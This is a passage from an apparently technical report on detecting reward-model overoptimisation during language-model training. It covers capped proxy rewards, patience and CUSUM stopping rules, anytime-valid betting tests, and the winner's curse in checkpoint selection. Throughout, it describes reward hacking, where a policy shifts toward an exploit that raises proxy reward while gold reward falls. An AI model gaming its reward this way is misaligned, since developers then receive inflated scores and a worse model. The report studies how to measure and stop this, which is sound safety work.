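A policy can change while its average proxy reward stays constant. In the earlier three-response example, the proxy rewards were 0, 1 and 2, the gold rewards were 0, 1 and −1, and gold reward under exponential reweighting peaked at an average proxy reward of 0.40. At least two other policies have that same average. One gives the good response 40% of the time and the worthless one otherwise, for a gold reward of 0.40. The other gives the exploit 20% of the time and the worthless response otherwise, for a gold reward of −0.20. Training could drift from the first to the second without changing the average proxy reward, so the developer would still need to monitor gold reward.

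Capping the proxy reward of each response avoids this particular problem. If the cap is 1, the good response and the exploit get the same proxy reward, so exponential reweighting keeps them at their original ratio of nine to one while the probability of the worthless response falls towards zero. Gold reward then rises towards 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and never falls, whereas without the cap it peaks at 0.144.

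A calibration curve can show where to put such a cap. In the example with g(u) = 2u − 1.5u⁴, a cap at the median would make the policy choose equally among the top half of responses, for an average gold reward of 0.92. This is higher than best-of-n achieves at any n. Further optimisation against the capped reward would not reduce this average, as long as the policy only reweights responses that the calibration covered.

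## How should a noisy gold signal trigger a stop?

The simplest approach is a patience rule, which halts the run after k consecutive declines in the gold score. Its main weakness is that noise alone can trigger it. Suppose gold reward has levelled off and each evaluation adds independent noise. Any three successive scores are then equally likely to come in any of six orders, one of which is steadily downward, so with k = 2 each window of three scores has a one-in-six chance of causing a false stop. In general, the probability of k declines in a row from a given point is 1/(k + 1)!.

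A run contains many overlapping windows, so the risk builds up.

| k | Chance of a false stop per window | Chance within ten evaluations | Average evaluations until a false stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | almost 100% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 17% | 77% | 7.9 |
| 3 | 4.2% | 23% | 30 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 4% | 144 |

A larger k also delays justified stops, because a single lucky score resets the count. And the rule treats small and large declines alike. If the true gold reward falls by half a standard error between evaluations, the chance that three scores come in descending order is only 34%, compared with 17% when the reward is flat.

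Another version stops when the score has not improved for k evaluations. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), which studies models that repeatedly train themselves, includes this rule in its comparison, with k = 2. If "improve" means beating the best score so far, this version stops even sooner on a flat stretch. After five scores, there is a 5/7 chance (71%) that neither of the next two is a new best.

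*ScoreStop* (Hines and Hines, 2026) argues that patience has no interpretable scale, because the same k can behave differently with another dataset, sample size or metric. The paper is about decision trees, but the table shows the same problem here. k = 2 can be cautious or reckless, depending on the noise, the number of evaluations and the slope of the gold curve.

### A patience rule in simulation

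*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a patience rule on a simulated platform where many customers' training runs share the same GPUs. The rule counts how many times in a row a run's score has fallen. When the count reaches 2 for a reinforcement learning run, the platform ends the run, frees its GPUs and keeps its best checkpoint.

In the main test, 80% of the runs used reinforcement learning against a reward model. In 60% of these, the simulator made the gold score peak between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fall. In the other 40%, the score kept rising to the end, apart from noise. The rule stopped 99% of the runs that peaked (its recall). Of the runs it stopped, 98% had peaked (its precision). Its false-positive rate was 1.5%.

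Two simpler rules did much worse. Halting every reinforcement learning run at 50% or 65% of its planned length caught all the runs that peaked, but 43% of the runs it halted were still improving. Halting when the training loss levelled off missed 62% of the runs that peaked, and again 43% of the runs it halted were still improving, because the loss flattened at about the same time whether or not a run peaked. The fixed-length rules saved the most compute, so a developer who looked only at compute would have preferred them.

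The fixed rules halt every reinforcement learning run, including all the healthy ones, yet their reported false-positive rate is only 64.5%. The calculation apparently also counts healthy runs from other kinds of training, which these rules never halt. If we count only healthy reinforcement learning runs, the fixed rules' rate is 100%, and the patience rule's rate rises from 1.5% to about 2.3%, which is still low.

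These results come from a simulator whose curves the researchers built either to peak or to keep rising. None of the reinforcement learning curves levelled off, and a patience rule makes most of its mistakes on curves that do. The platform also evaluated each run only about six times, which explains how the false-positive rate can be so far below one in six. Gold reward mostly levelled off in the real runs in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, and the same rule would probably have halted many of them by chance. Zhang and colleagues say replaying real training records is the main check still missing.

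*BuggyMLE* (2026) provides evidence against fixed stopping points, though. It trained models to repair machine-learning code with bugs added to it, using three mixes of task difficulty. Held-out performance eventually fell in all three runs. With only easy tasks, it declined after step 150, and with only hard tasks, it dropped sharply after step 400. With all difficulties in sequence, it declined after step 72 of the final, hard stage.

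The simulated patience rule got gradually worse as noise increased. Scores declined by 0.10 to 0.30 after the peak. When the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 0.05, precision was 91% and recall was 89%. At 0.12, they were 81% and 70%. For a test with right-or-wrong answers and accuracy near 50%, these noise levels correspond to about 100 and 17 items per evaluation. The simulated noise was independent from one evaluation to the next, and Zhang and colleagues expect more false positives if it is not.

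The rule stopped sooner with more frequent evaluation. It saved 24% of the planned compute with evaluations every 5% of progress, 10% with evaluations every 15%, and less than 1% with evaluations every 30%. But the more frequent schedules also used more gold data, so this comparison does not show how to divide a fixed budget of gold data. The savings may also include compute from healthy runs that the rule stopped by mistake, because more evaluations give noise more chances to produce two declines.

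### Adding up evidence of a decline

A better rule would take account of how far the score has fallen and remember earlier evidence. CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), a classic method for detecting a change in a stream of data, does both. For each new score, the developer calculates a likelihood ratio L, which is how many times more probable the score would be if gold reward had dropped than if it had not. The running evidence M is then

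M_n = L_n × max(M_{n−1}, 1),

and the developer halts the run when M reaches a threshold. The max stops good scores from early in the run from counting against a later decline. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, note that CUSUM is optimal when the developer knows how scores are distributed before and after the drop. Among rules with the same average time to a false alarm, none has a shorter worst-case average delay.

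Suppose gold reward has been 60, each score has a standard error of 2 points, and the developer wants to detect a drop to 58. If the noise is normally distributed, L is exp((59 − score)/2). The next six scores are as follows.

| Score | 60 | 58 | 59 | 57 | 58 | 56 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood ratio L | 0.61 | 1.65 | 1.00 | 2.72 | 1.65 | 4.48 |
| Evidence M | 0.61 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 4.48 | 7.39 | 33.1 |

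With a threshold of 20, CUSUM halts the run at the sixth score. A patience rule with k = 2 does not halt it, because the scores never fall twice in a row. If gold reward stayed at 60, CUSUM would raise a false alarm after about 120 evaluations on average. It would detect a lasting drop to 58 in about six evaluations.

During training, the developer does not know the peak gold reward in advance, and gold reward usually rises before the peak instead of staying constant. The developer can compare the current checkpoint directly with the best saved one without knowing the peak.

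### Tests that allow repeated checking

A standard significance test is unsuitable for this comparison because its error rate holds only if the developer checks the results once, at a sample size chosen in advance. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models and examined the results 200 times as they came in. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of the simulations.

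An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate however often the developer checks the data and whenever they stop. Such tests are usually based on an e-process. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) defines an e-process as a sequence of non-negative numbers whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the hypothesis under test is true. We can think of it as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler is unlikely to get rich.

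By Ville's inequality, if the hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20, which happens with probability P. The average final wealth is then at least 20 × P. But it cannot be more than 1, so P is at most 1/20.

### Testing whether the current checkpoint is worse

During training, the developer tests the hypothesis that the current checkpoint is no worse than the best so far. The developer gives both checkpoints the same items and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. If the hypothesis is true, the current checkpoint should get at most half of the remaining items wrong. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a test of this form to decide whether an AI agent should keep a change to its own prompt.

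Suppose the gambler bets 30% of their wealth on each item where the checkpoints differ. The wealth is multiplied by 1.3 if the current checkpoint loses the item and by 0.7 if it wins. With even odds, the average multiplier is exactly 1. If the current checkpoint really loses 65% of these items, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.65 × ln(1.3) + 0.35 × ln(0.7) = 0.0457

per item. Reaching 20 requires a growth of ln(20) = 3.00, which takes about 66 items. If the checkpoints differ on one item in five, the developer needs about 330 items in all, and the current checkpoint is 6 percentage points less accurate than the best.

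Scoring both checkpoints on the same items helps because it removes the variation between easy and hard items from the comparison. If both checkpoints are right about half the time, the difference between their scores on 330 shared items has a standard error of about 2.4 points. With a separate set of 330 items for each checkpoint, the standard error would be about 3.9 points.

The size of the bet does not affect the error guarantee, but it greatly changes how quickly the test detects a decline. The table shows roughly how many differing items it takes for the wealth to reach 20.

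| Current checkpoint loses | Bet 10% | Bet 30% | Bet 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% of differing items | 600 | rarely reaches 20 | rarely reaches 20 |
| 60% | 200 | 200 | rarely reaches 20 |
| 65% | 120 | 66 | 143 |
| 75% | 66 | 28 | 23 |

The best bet is the loss rate minus the win rate, which is 30% when the checkpoint loses 65% of the time. The developer does not know the loss rate in advance, so Khosravi and Huo average the wealth of five gamblers who bet between 3% and 50%. Averaging takes about 96 items instead of 66 when the loss rate is 65%, but the test still works if the true rate is quite different.

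The bet can also adapt to the results so far. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) uses a formula that here becomes (losses − wins)/(1 + number of items), limited to between 0 and 50%. After 26 losses and 14 wins, the next bet is 12/41, or 29%. The guarantee still holds because each bet depends only on earlier items.

When gold scores are not simply right or wrong, the gambler can bet on the size of the difference between the two checkpoints' scores. If every score lies between 0 and 1, the multiplier is 1 + bet × (best checkpoint's score − current checkpoint's score).

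### Extending the guarantee to a whole run

If the test at each checkpoint has a 5% chance of triggering a false stop, a run with 20 independent tests has about a 64% chance of at least one. *PACE* states that its guarantee applies to each proposed change, not to the whole sequence.

Keeping one gambler for the whole run would control the overall error rate but could make the test very slow. While the model is improving, the current checkpoint wins most comparisons and the gambler loses money. If the checkpoint loses only 35% of 60 differing items, a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets 30% of their money on each item typically ends up with about 0.0002 units. If the checkpoint then starts losing 65% of differing items, the gambler would need about 184 more of them to get back to 1 unit.

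One solution is to start a new gambler at each checkpoint. With 20 checkpoints, each gambler starts with 1/20 of a unit and bets that later checkpoints are worse than the best one at that moment. The developer stops the run when the gamblers' combined wealth reaches 20 units. If the model never becomes worse than an earlier checkpoint, no gambler can expect to profit, so the chance of a false stop is at most 5% for the whole run. A gambler who starts just as the decline begins must multiply their money by 400 to reach the threshold alone. This takes about 131 differing items at a 65% loss rate, twice as many as the single test needs. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) uses a more general version that divides the starting money among an unlimited number of possible starting times.

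Another solution is to reset the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1, as CUSUM does. Shin and colleagues prove that the average time to a false alarm is then at least as large as the threshold. This guarantee is weaker, because a false alarm will happen if the run continues long enough. The probability of a false alarm within m observations is at most m divided by the threshold. To keep that probability to at most 5% over 1,000 differing items, the developer needs a threshold of 20,000, which takes about 217 items to reach at a 65% loss rate.

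All of this assumes that each bet uses fresh items. If the same items were used to choose the best checkpoint, that checkpoint will tend to score higher on them than the current one, even when the two are equally good. The next section covers this problem.

### Whether to require proof of harm or proof of gain

The tests above stop the run only when there is strong evidence of harm, so training continues when the evidence is unclear. A developer could instead reverse the hypothesis and continue only while there is strong evidence of gain. With too little gold data to show either harm or gain, the first approach continues training and the second stops it.

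ZayxShawn keeps a change only if a betting test shows that it brings a gain. In tests on small models whose answers varied randomly, with no large improvement available, a simpler rule that accepted every higher-scoring change kept 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72% and 100% of these brought no improvement on a separate set of questions, and the smallest model became 4.9 points worse. The betting test kept fewer than one change per run on average, but it can miss small gains. When one available change was worth about 18 points, the betting test gained 14 points on average, while the simpler rule gained the full 18 but also kept some harmful changes.

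Small gains are a bigger problem in training because a block often adds very little. If a new checkpoint wins 52% of the items on which it differs from the old one, proving the gain at the 5% level takes about 3,700 such items, even with the best possible bet. A developer who insisted on proof of a gain after every block would usually stop long before the peak.

*ScoreStop* also puts the burden of proof on continuing. After each round, it tests whether the next update would still change the error on held-out data, and it stops if the evidence is too weak. For a policy, the corresponding quantity would be the covariance between gold and proxy reward within each prompt, since this determines whether the next small step raises gold reward. Suppose this covariance averages 0.02 across 200 prompts, and its root mean square is 0.2. The test statistic by Hines and Hines is then

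200 × 0.02² / 0.2² = 2.0,

which is below the 5% threshold of 3.84, so the developer would stop. With the same figures from 400 prompts, the statistic is 4.0 and the developer would continue. The run has the same prospects in both cases, and only the amount of gold data differs.

Requiring proof of harm before stopping is usually better if the developer saves checkpoints, because training too long then mainly wastes compute. Requiring proof of gain before continuing makes more sense when the developer cannot go back to an earlier version, or when people are already using the model as it trains. Neither rule compares the expected gain from the next block with its cost, as the Bellman equation does.

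A developer can also run both tests side by side. Lee and colleagues do this to decide when a model should stop reasoning about a problem. In one test, a gambler bets that a signal, such as the stability of the model's answer, is above its recent trend. In the other, a gambler bets that the signal is falling. If the first test succeeds, the model gives its current answer, and if the second does, it hands the problem to a fallback. In training, the developer could save the current checkpoint as the new best if the test for gain succeeds, and halt the run if the test for harm succeeds. The developer also needs a default in case neither test succeeds before the gold budget runs out.

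Lee and colleagues point out that their guarantee covers how the signal moves, not whether the model's answer is correct. An anytime-valid test has the same limit here. It controls errors from random noise, but if the gold judge shares the proxy's errors, the test will reliably track the wrong quantity.

### How long detection takes

Gold reward usually falls slowly just after the peak, so the decline is hard to detect at first. Suppose the current checkpoint loses 51% of differing items one block after the peak, 52% after two blocks, and so on. Each block supplies 40 differing items out of 200, and the 20 gamblers each bet 30%. Ignoring chance variation, the test stops the run in the fifteenth block, when the model is about 6 points less accurate than at its peak. A developer who saved checkpoints can recover those 6 points but loses 15 blocks of compute.

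For a sudden and lasting drop, Saha and Ramdas show that the delay is at most about

ln(A) / I evaluations, where I = (drop)² / (2 × variance of one score),

as the threshold A becomes very large. The drop matters a great deal, because halving it makes the delay four times as long. A stricter error rate matters less, because A appears inside a logarithm. For example, limiting the chance of a false stop to 5% over 30 evaluations requires A = 600. If the drop is 2 points and each score has a standard error of 2 points, I is 0.5 and the delay is about 13 evaluations. Making the error rate ten times stricter adds fewer than five.

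A stopping rule that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, rather than the average time to one, adds a further delay that grows with the logarithm of the time before the drop. Saha and Ramdas assume that scores have one fixed distribution before the drop and another after it, so a gradual decline will take longer to detect than the formula suggests.

### Frequent or precise evaluations

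The same formula shows that, with a fixed gold budget, it makes little difference whether the developer evaluates often or precisely. Using four times as many items per evaluation cuts the variance to a quarter, which shortens the delay from 13 evaluations to about three, so the developer uses the same number of items either way.

The paired test behaves similarly. Suppose the developer can use five gold items per training step and compares two schedules, one with 100 items every 20 steps and one with 400 items every 80 steps. A sudden drop of 6 points takes about 655 items to detect with the 20 gamblers. That requires seven of the small evaluations, with an average delay of about 130 steps, or two of the large ones, with an average delay of about 120. Frequent evaluations detect a collapse sooner. A drop of 40 points might take only 60 items to detect, so one evaluation of either size is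 enough, and the average wait for it is 10 steps with the frequent schedule and 40 with the other.

This near-equality depends on using a rule that adds up evidence across evaluations. A patience rule uses only the order of the scores, so splitting the budget into small evaluations mostly gives it more chances to stop by mistake. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on reinforcement learning for language models, mentions a 36-item evaluation whose results changed order when it was expanded to 500 items. This is not surprising, because near 50% accuracy, a 36-item score has a 95% margin of error of about 16 points, compared with 4.4 points for 500 items. A developer who reads each score on its own therefore needs large evaluations, but one who uses an e-process can use even a 36-item evaluation, because its evidence carries over to the next one.

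A few large evaluations may also take less time than many small ones with the same total number of items, because each evaluation requires loading a checkpoint and setting up.

Evaluations need not be evenly spaced. *Manifold Bandits* (2026), which studies how to choose training tasks, evaluates every 10 steps until step 250 and every 50 steps after that, because models change fastest early on. The paper acknowledges that this may miss brief regressions later in the run. To find a stopping point, a developer would instead want to evaluate rarely while gold reward is clearly rising and more often around the expected peak.

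A forecast could show when to concentrate evaluations. *SimHack* simulates how a model's behaviour changes during training and predicts when reward hacking will become detectable. In a study based on 325 training runs on programming problems, its median error was 11.3% of the true onset time. If it predicted an onset near step 400, the developer might start evaluating more often at around step 300 to leave a margin for larger errors. Gold reward may peak before hacking becomes detectable, so some earlier evaluations are still necessary. With anytime-valid tests, the developer can change the schedule in response to earlier results without losing the error guarantee.

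### Stopping certificates for gradient descent

A stopping rule can be based on the training process alone, without gold measurements, but it then only shows that the training objective is close to its best possible value. *Stopping Rules for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences* (Aolaritei and Jordan, 2025) gives such a rule for some problems. It applies to stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, in which each step uses a noisy estimate of the direction that reduces the objective fastest. The paper derives an upper limit on the gap between the objective's value at the average of the points visited so far and its best possible value. The limit holds at every step simultaneously with, for example, 95% probability, so the developer can check it continuously and stop once it falls below a chosen tolerance.

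The calculation uses the step sizes, the sizes of the observed gradients, and limits on the gradient noise and the distance to the best solution. It also requires the objective to be convex, or bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck. The objective for a neural network policy is not convex in the network's weights. For non-convex objectives, Aolaritei and Jordan can certify only that the average squared gradient along the path is small, assuming the objective is smooth. A small gradient may mean that the policy is on a plateau far from the best solution. The proof also requires gradient estimates that are right on average, but common reinforcement learning algorithms deliberately limit some updates, which can bias the estimates.

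Even without these problems, the certificate would apply to the wrong quantity, because training maximises the proxy reward. In the earlier three-response example, the average proxy reward is a linear function of the response probabilities, so maximising it over those probabilities is a convex problem. A developer using a certificate there would stop once the proxy reward was close to its maximum of 2. By then, the policy would almost always choose the exploit, and gold reward would be close to −1.

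## How far can the best-scoring checkpoint be trusted?

The checkpoint with the highest measured gold reward is usually a sensible one to keep, but its score is probably too high. Some of its lead is likely to be luck, because picking the highest score favours checkpoints that were lucky in the evaluation, a bias known as the winner's curse. A developer who plans to return to the best earlier checkpoint may therefore choose the wrong one, and the inflated best score makes later checkpoints look worse by comparison than they are.

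### The size of the winner's curse

Suppose a run has saved K checkpoints whose true gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and each evaluation adds an independent normal error with standard deviation e. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). The highest score is on average κ·√(s² + e²) above the mean, where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables. κ is 1.03 for K = 4, 1.54 for K = 10 and 2.16 for K = 40.

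Only a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of a measured lead is real on average. This is the same shrinkage that applied to a proxy with Gaussian noise. Therefore

real lead = s²/(s² + e²) · √(s² + e²) · κ

overstatement = e²/(s² + e²) · √(s² + e²) · κ.

Suppose ten checkpoints have accuracy near 50% and a true spread of 2 percentage points. With 200 items per evaluation, the standard error e is √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 points. The best score is then about 6 points above the average score, but only 1.5 of those points reflect higher true accuracy. The table gives the result for other numbers of items.

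| Items per evaluation | Noise e (points) | Overstatement (points) | Real lead over the average checkpoint (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.7 |

With perfect measurement, the real lead would be 3.1 points. Under these assumptions, the highest-scoring checkpoint is still the best choice in every row, because a higher score always means a higher expected true value.

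Evaluating more checkpoints, with the same number of items for each, increases both the real lead and the overstatement. Forty checkpoints with 200 items each give a real lead of 2.1 points and an overstatement of 6.7. Ten checkpoints with 800 items each take the same number of evaluations, but give a real lead of 2.3 points and an overstatement of 1.8.

### Shared items and neighbouring checkpoints

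The formula assumes independent errors, but developers normally test every checkpoint on the same items. As in the paired test, the difficulty of the items cancels out, and only the noise specific to each checkpoint matters. If two equally accurate checkpoints disagree on one item in five, this noise is √(0.1/200), or 2.2 points. The overstatement falls from 4.7 to 2.6 points, the same as if each checkpoint were tested on its own set of 500 items.

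The formula also treats the checkpoints' true qualities as independent, but neighbouring checkpoints are usually similar, so which of them scores best is mostly luck. Suppose ten late checkpoints have a true spread of half a point and disagree on 5% of the 200 items. The winner's real lead is then 0.3 points, and its score is overstated by 1.6 points.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) measured how much scores vary late in pre-training. Over the final 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models, accuracy on a set of science questions had a range of 1.7 points. The range of 30 independent normal values averages about 4.1 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 points here. A half-point lead over the next checkpoint would therefore mean little. Across benchmarks, this late variation closely tracked the variation from changing the random starting weights or the order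 of the data, so a developer with only one run can use its late checkpoints as a rough guide to which benchmarks are noisy.

A developer can average the weights of several checkpoints instead of picking one. Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, found that the error of averaged models changed smoothly during training while that of single models fluctuated wildly, which makes the averaged curve more reliable for early stopping. Averaging can also change the stopping point. On an image dataset with about 40% of its labels wrong, single models reached their lowest error at around epoch 5, while averaged models, combined across eight runs, reached theirs at around epoch 60.

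Ranjan and colleagues suggest that averaging checkpoints suppresses the influence of wrong labels, which pull different checkpoints in different directions. But overoptimised checkpoints may all have learned the same exploit, which averaging would probably not remove.

### Inflation from reusing a small set

Hu and Tang (2026) measured the curse directly in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They had a language model rewrite its own instructions for a task over 20 rounds. Each round produced up to four new versions, and the loop kept the highest-scoring one if it beat the current version. Every round used the same selection items, and the researchers checked the results on 600 held-out items.

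In a pre-registered study with eight runs per setting, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the loop had 16 selection items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. When the task was sorting bank customers' messages, the 16-item score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Larger selection sets also led to better instructions on a question-sorting task, where the held-out gain of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. They made no clear difference on school mathematics.

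The formula was fairly accurate for the first decision of each run, before any reuse. Using estimates of the average effect and spread from earlier pilot runs, it predicted average overstatements of 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3 points for 16, 64 and 256 items. The actual figures were 9.1, 3.2 and 0.1. For individual combinations of model and task, it was sometimes wrong by several points.

They also tested GEPA, a program that searches for better instructions and returns the version with the highest validation score. This is closer to choosing among saved checkpoints. Starting from an instruction that was already good and using 16 validation items, the reported gains were 25 points on each of two tasks, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 items, the reported gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points and the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9. For the 16-item runs, the formula predicted overstatements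 of 15 and 12 points, but the actual overstatements were 23 and 21. The formula does not account for GEPA having already used the same items to choose which versions to build on.

### Stricter rules for accepting a change

An optimisation loop will accept a harmful change if noise makes it look good. Suppose a change lowers accuracy by 3.5 points and the noise in the measured gain has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The change still has a 16% chance of scoring higher, and when it does, the apparent gain averages 1.9 points.

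Hu and Tang give the best threshold for a single decision. If the effects of possible changes have mean μ and standard deviation s, and the measured gain has independent noise e, the developer should accept a change only if its measured gain exceeds

−μ·e²/s².

With e = 3.5 and s = 2, if the mean effect is −1 point, the developer should accept a change only if it scores at least about 3.1 points higher. If the mean effect is +1 point, the threshold falls to −3.1, so even a change that scores 3 points lower should be accepted. In training, this rule favours the newer checkpoint early in a run, when most blocks help, and the older one after the expected peak.

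With 16 fresh items, a threshold of this kind, calibrated on pilot runs, did 0.77 points better per decision than the simple rule of accepting every higher score. But over whole runs that reused their items, it ended 2.1 points behind the simple rule on average (standard error 1.1). Choosing on half the items and confirming on the other half ended 1.6 points behind (standard error 1.2). A standard significance test at the 5% level gave up 7 to 12 points on question sorting because it rejected nearly every change, good or bad.

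One possible reason is that reusing the same items already makes the simple rule strict. Part of the current version's score comes from luck on these particular items, and a new version must beat that inflated score unless it inherits the same luck. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. In a small test with three runs, drawing fresh items every round doubled the number of accepted changes but gave a smaller final gain, 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The fresh-item runs also had fewer valid candidates per round, so this is weak evidence that lock-in helps.

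These loops edit instructions rather than weights, which affects the comparison between rules. Each accepted instruction is the starting point for the next round, so a rule that rejects too many edits slows the whole search. In ordinary training, the next update starts from the latest weights, whichever checkpoint the developer has marked as best. A strict rule for replacing the best checkpoint therefore doesn't slow training unless the developer restarts from that checkpoint. The winner's curse applies to any selection from noisy scores, although its size will differ.

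### Checkpoints from actual training runs

In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) tested whether choosing a checkpoint beats keeping the last one. They studied models trained to imitate example answers, with 10 to 31 saved checkpoints per run. Across 60 mathematics runs, choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on about 300 validation examples gained 0.01 points over the final checkpoint on separate test questions, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35. Choosing the checkpoint that most often agreed with the others gained 0.15 points, and the interval again included zero.

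More validation data helped. When checkpoints were selected by validation accuracy, going from 32 examples to about 300 raised test accuracy by 0.32 points. In 12 new runs on commonsense questions, going from 32 to 1,024 raised it by 0.87 points, but the selected checkpoint then beat the final one by only 0.09 points, and that difference was unresolved. Choosing by validation loss was worse than keeping the final checkpoint, by 0.70 points in the mathematics runs.

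The researchers then split the test questions in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and scored it on both. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on the half used for choosing and by 0.05 points on the other, so almost all the apparent gain was luck.

These runs had no proxy reward to overoptimise, and the final checkpoint was often about as good as any. Selecting a checkpoint helps much more when gold reward has collapsed. Yang and colleagues' science run fell 22 points from its peak, so even a poor choice from around the peak would have easily beaten the final checkpoint.

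Verma describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to answer questions by searching documents. At step 750 it scored 66.7% and 41.7% on about 36 questions from each of two datasets. On 500 questions from each, the same model scored 55.6% and 35.0%, which is 11 and 7 points lower. Drops of this size are about what the formula predicts for the best of several checkpoints tested on so few questions. The training method that had looked best in its family was still ahead on the larger samples.

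Even on larger test sets of 500 questions each, two evaluations of the same model gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Verma suspects differences in the test files, the method of extracting answers, the search system or the checkpoint loaded, but does not resolve the conflict. The calculation of e accounts only for the choice of test items, so it would miss errors like these.

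*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes selecting checkpoints without a validation set, using rewards already in the training logs and giving most weight to the samples on which the model is most uncertain. The paper reports that, on mathematics, this method matches or beats selection by validation. But if the reward is an imperfect proxy, the method could favour a checkpoint well past the peak in gold reward, because it selects for the proxy.

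### What reuse does to a held-out set

If a developer saves 20 checkpoints from each of ten runs and keeps the best of all 200, κ rises to 2.75. In the first example, with 200 separate items per checkpoint, the overstatement would grow from 4.7 to about 8.5 points. The calculation assumes that earlier scores did not influence later runs. If they do, for example because the developer changes the learning rate after a low score, the training decisions depend partly on the held-out items and the overstatement can be larger.

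Reusing the same items also makes later checkpoints look worse. In the example with shared items, the best of ten checkpoints scores 2.6 points too high. Unless it has inherited the same lucky answers, an equally good new checkpoint will appear 2.6 points worse on those items and lose about 56% of the items on which the two differ. An anytime-valid test on those items could then falsely indicate a decline.

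Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, list checking a stopping condition as one way that people overfit a held-out set. In their simulation of overfitting, they generated 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples with random labels, so no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new data. An analyst then combined 500 features that correlated with the labels in both sets into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the held-out set.

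Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst submits a quantity to measure, and the program compares its average on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, the program returns the training average, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out items. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out average with some random noise added. It stops answering after a fixed number of these noisy answers. In the simulation, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of accuracy.

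For a training run, both averages would have to measure gold reward. The developer could use one set of gold items freely and access the other only through the program. Comparing proxy reward with gold reward would not work, because the gap between them is what the developer wants to measure, and that gap would quickly exhaust the budget.

The formal guarantee also needs far too much data. Suppose the developer wants 20 answers, all within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence, and sets a budget of five. With the constants in the theorem, this requires about 23 million held-out items. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their simulation and say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use.

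*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simpler method, designed for the public leaderboards of machine learning competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 5 points on a 100-point scale, the published best can change only about 20 times, however many models people submit. This limits how much anyone can learn about the held-out answers.

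The Ladder's proven error bound shrinks only with the cube root of the number of items. After 20 checkpoints with 1,000 items, it still allows an error of about 30 points at 95% confidence. The method did much better in practice. Blum and Hardt simulated an attacker who submits random answers, keeps the sets that score well and combines them by majority vote. Ordinary scoring made the combined answers look far better than chance, while a version of the Ladder whose margin is one standard error of the paired difference showed only a small bias. On 1,785 submissions to a real competition, this version barely changed the rankings, but those submissions had already shown little overfitting.

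Reusing a held-out set sometimes does little harm. Blum and Hardt think this may be because people who use the set only to check whether a new model is clearly better than the last best one are already following something like the Ladder. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this the leaderboard principle. It suits choosing a checkpoint, but a developer deciding when to stop must also know whether gold reward has fallen. The Ladder can't show this, because it gives the same output for a small gain, no change and a collapse.

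### Correcting the winner's score

Shrinkage corrects the score without any new data. If ten scores average 50% with a variance of 16.5 and noise accounts for 12.5, the remaining 4 is the estimate of s². A best score of 56.3% then shrinks to 50 + (4/16.5) × 6.3, or about 51.5%. But the estimate of s² is unreliable. With only ten independent scores, the variance of 16.5 has a standard error of about 8, so the developer can hardly tell whether the checkpoints differ.

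The alternative is to test only the chosen checkpoint and a reference, such as the starting model, on items that weren't used to choose the checkpoint. Hu and Tang compared how accurately the two corrections estimated the real gains from their loops. In the table, the typical error is the root-mean-square error, and all errors are in percentage points.

| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Bias, 16 selection items | Typical error, 16 selection items | Bias, 256 selection items | Typical error, 256 selection items |
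| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The loop's own score | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 | +1.8 | 4.7 |
| Shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 | −1.4 | 5.3 |
| 16 fresh items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 | +0.1 | 12.3 |
| 64 fresh items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| 128 fresh items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 5.1 |

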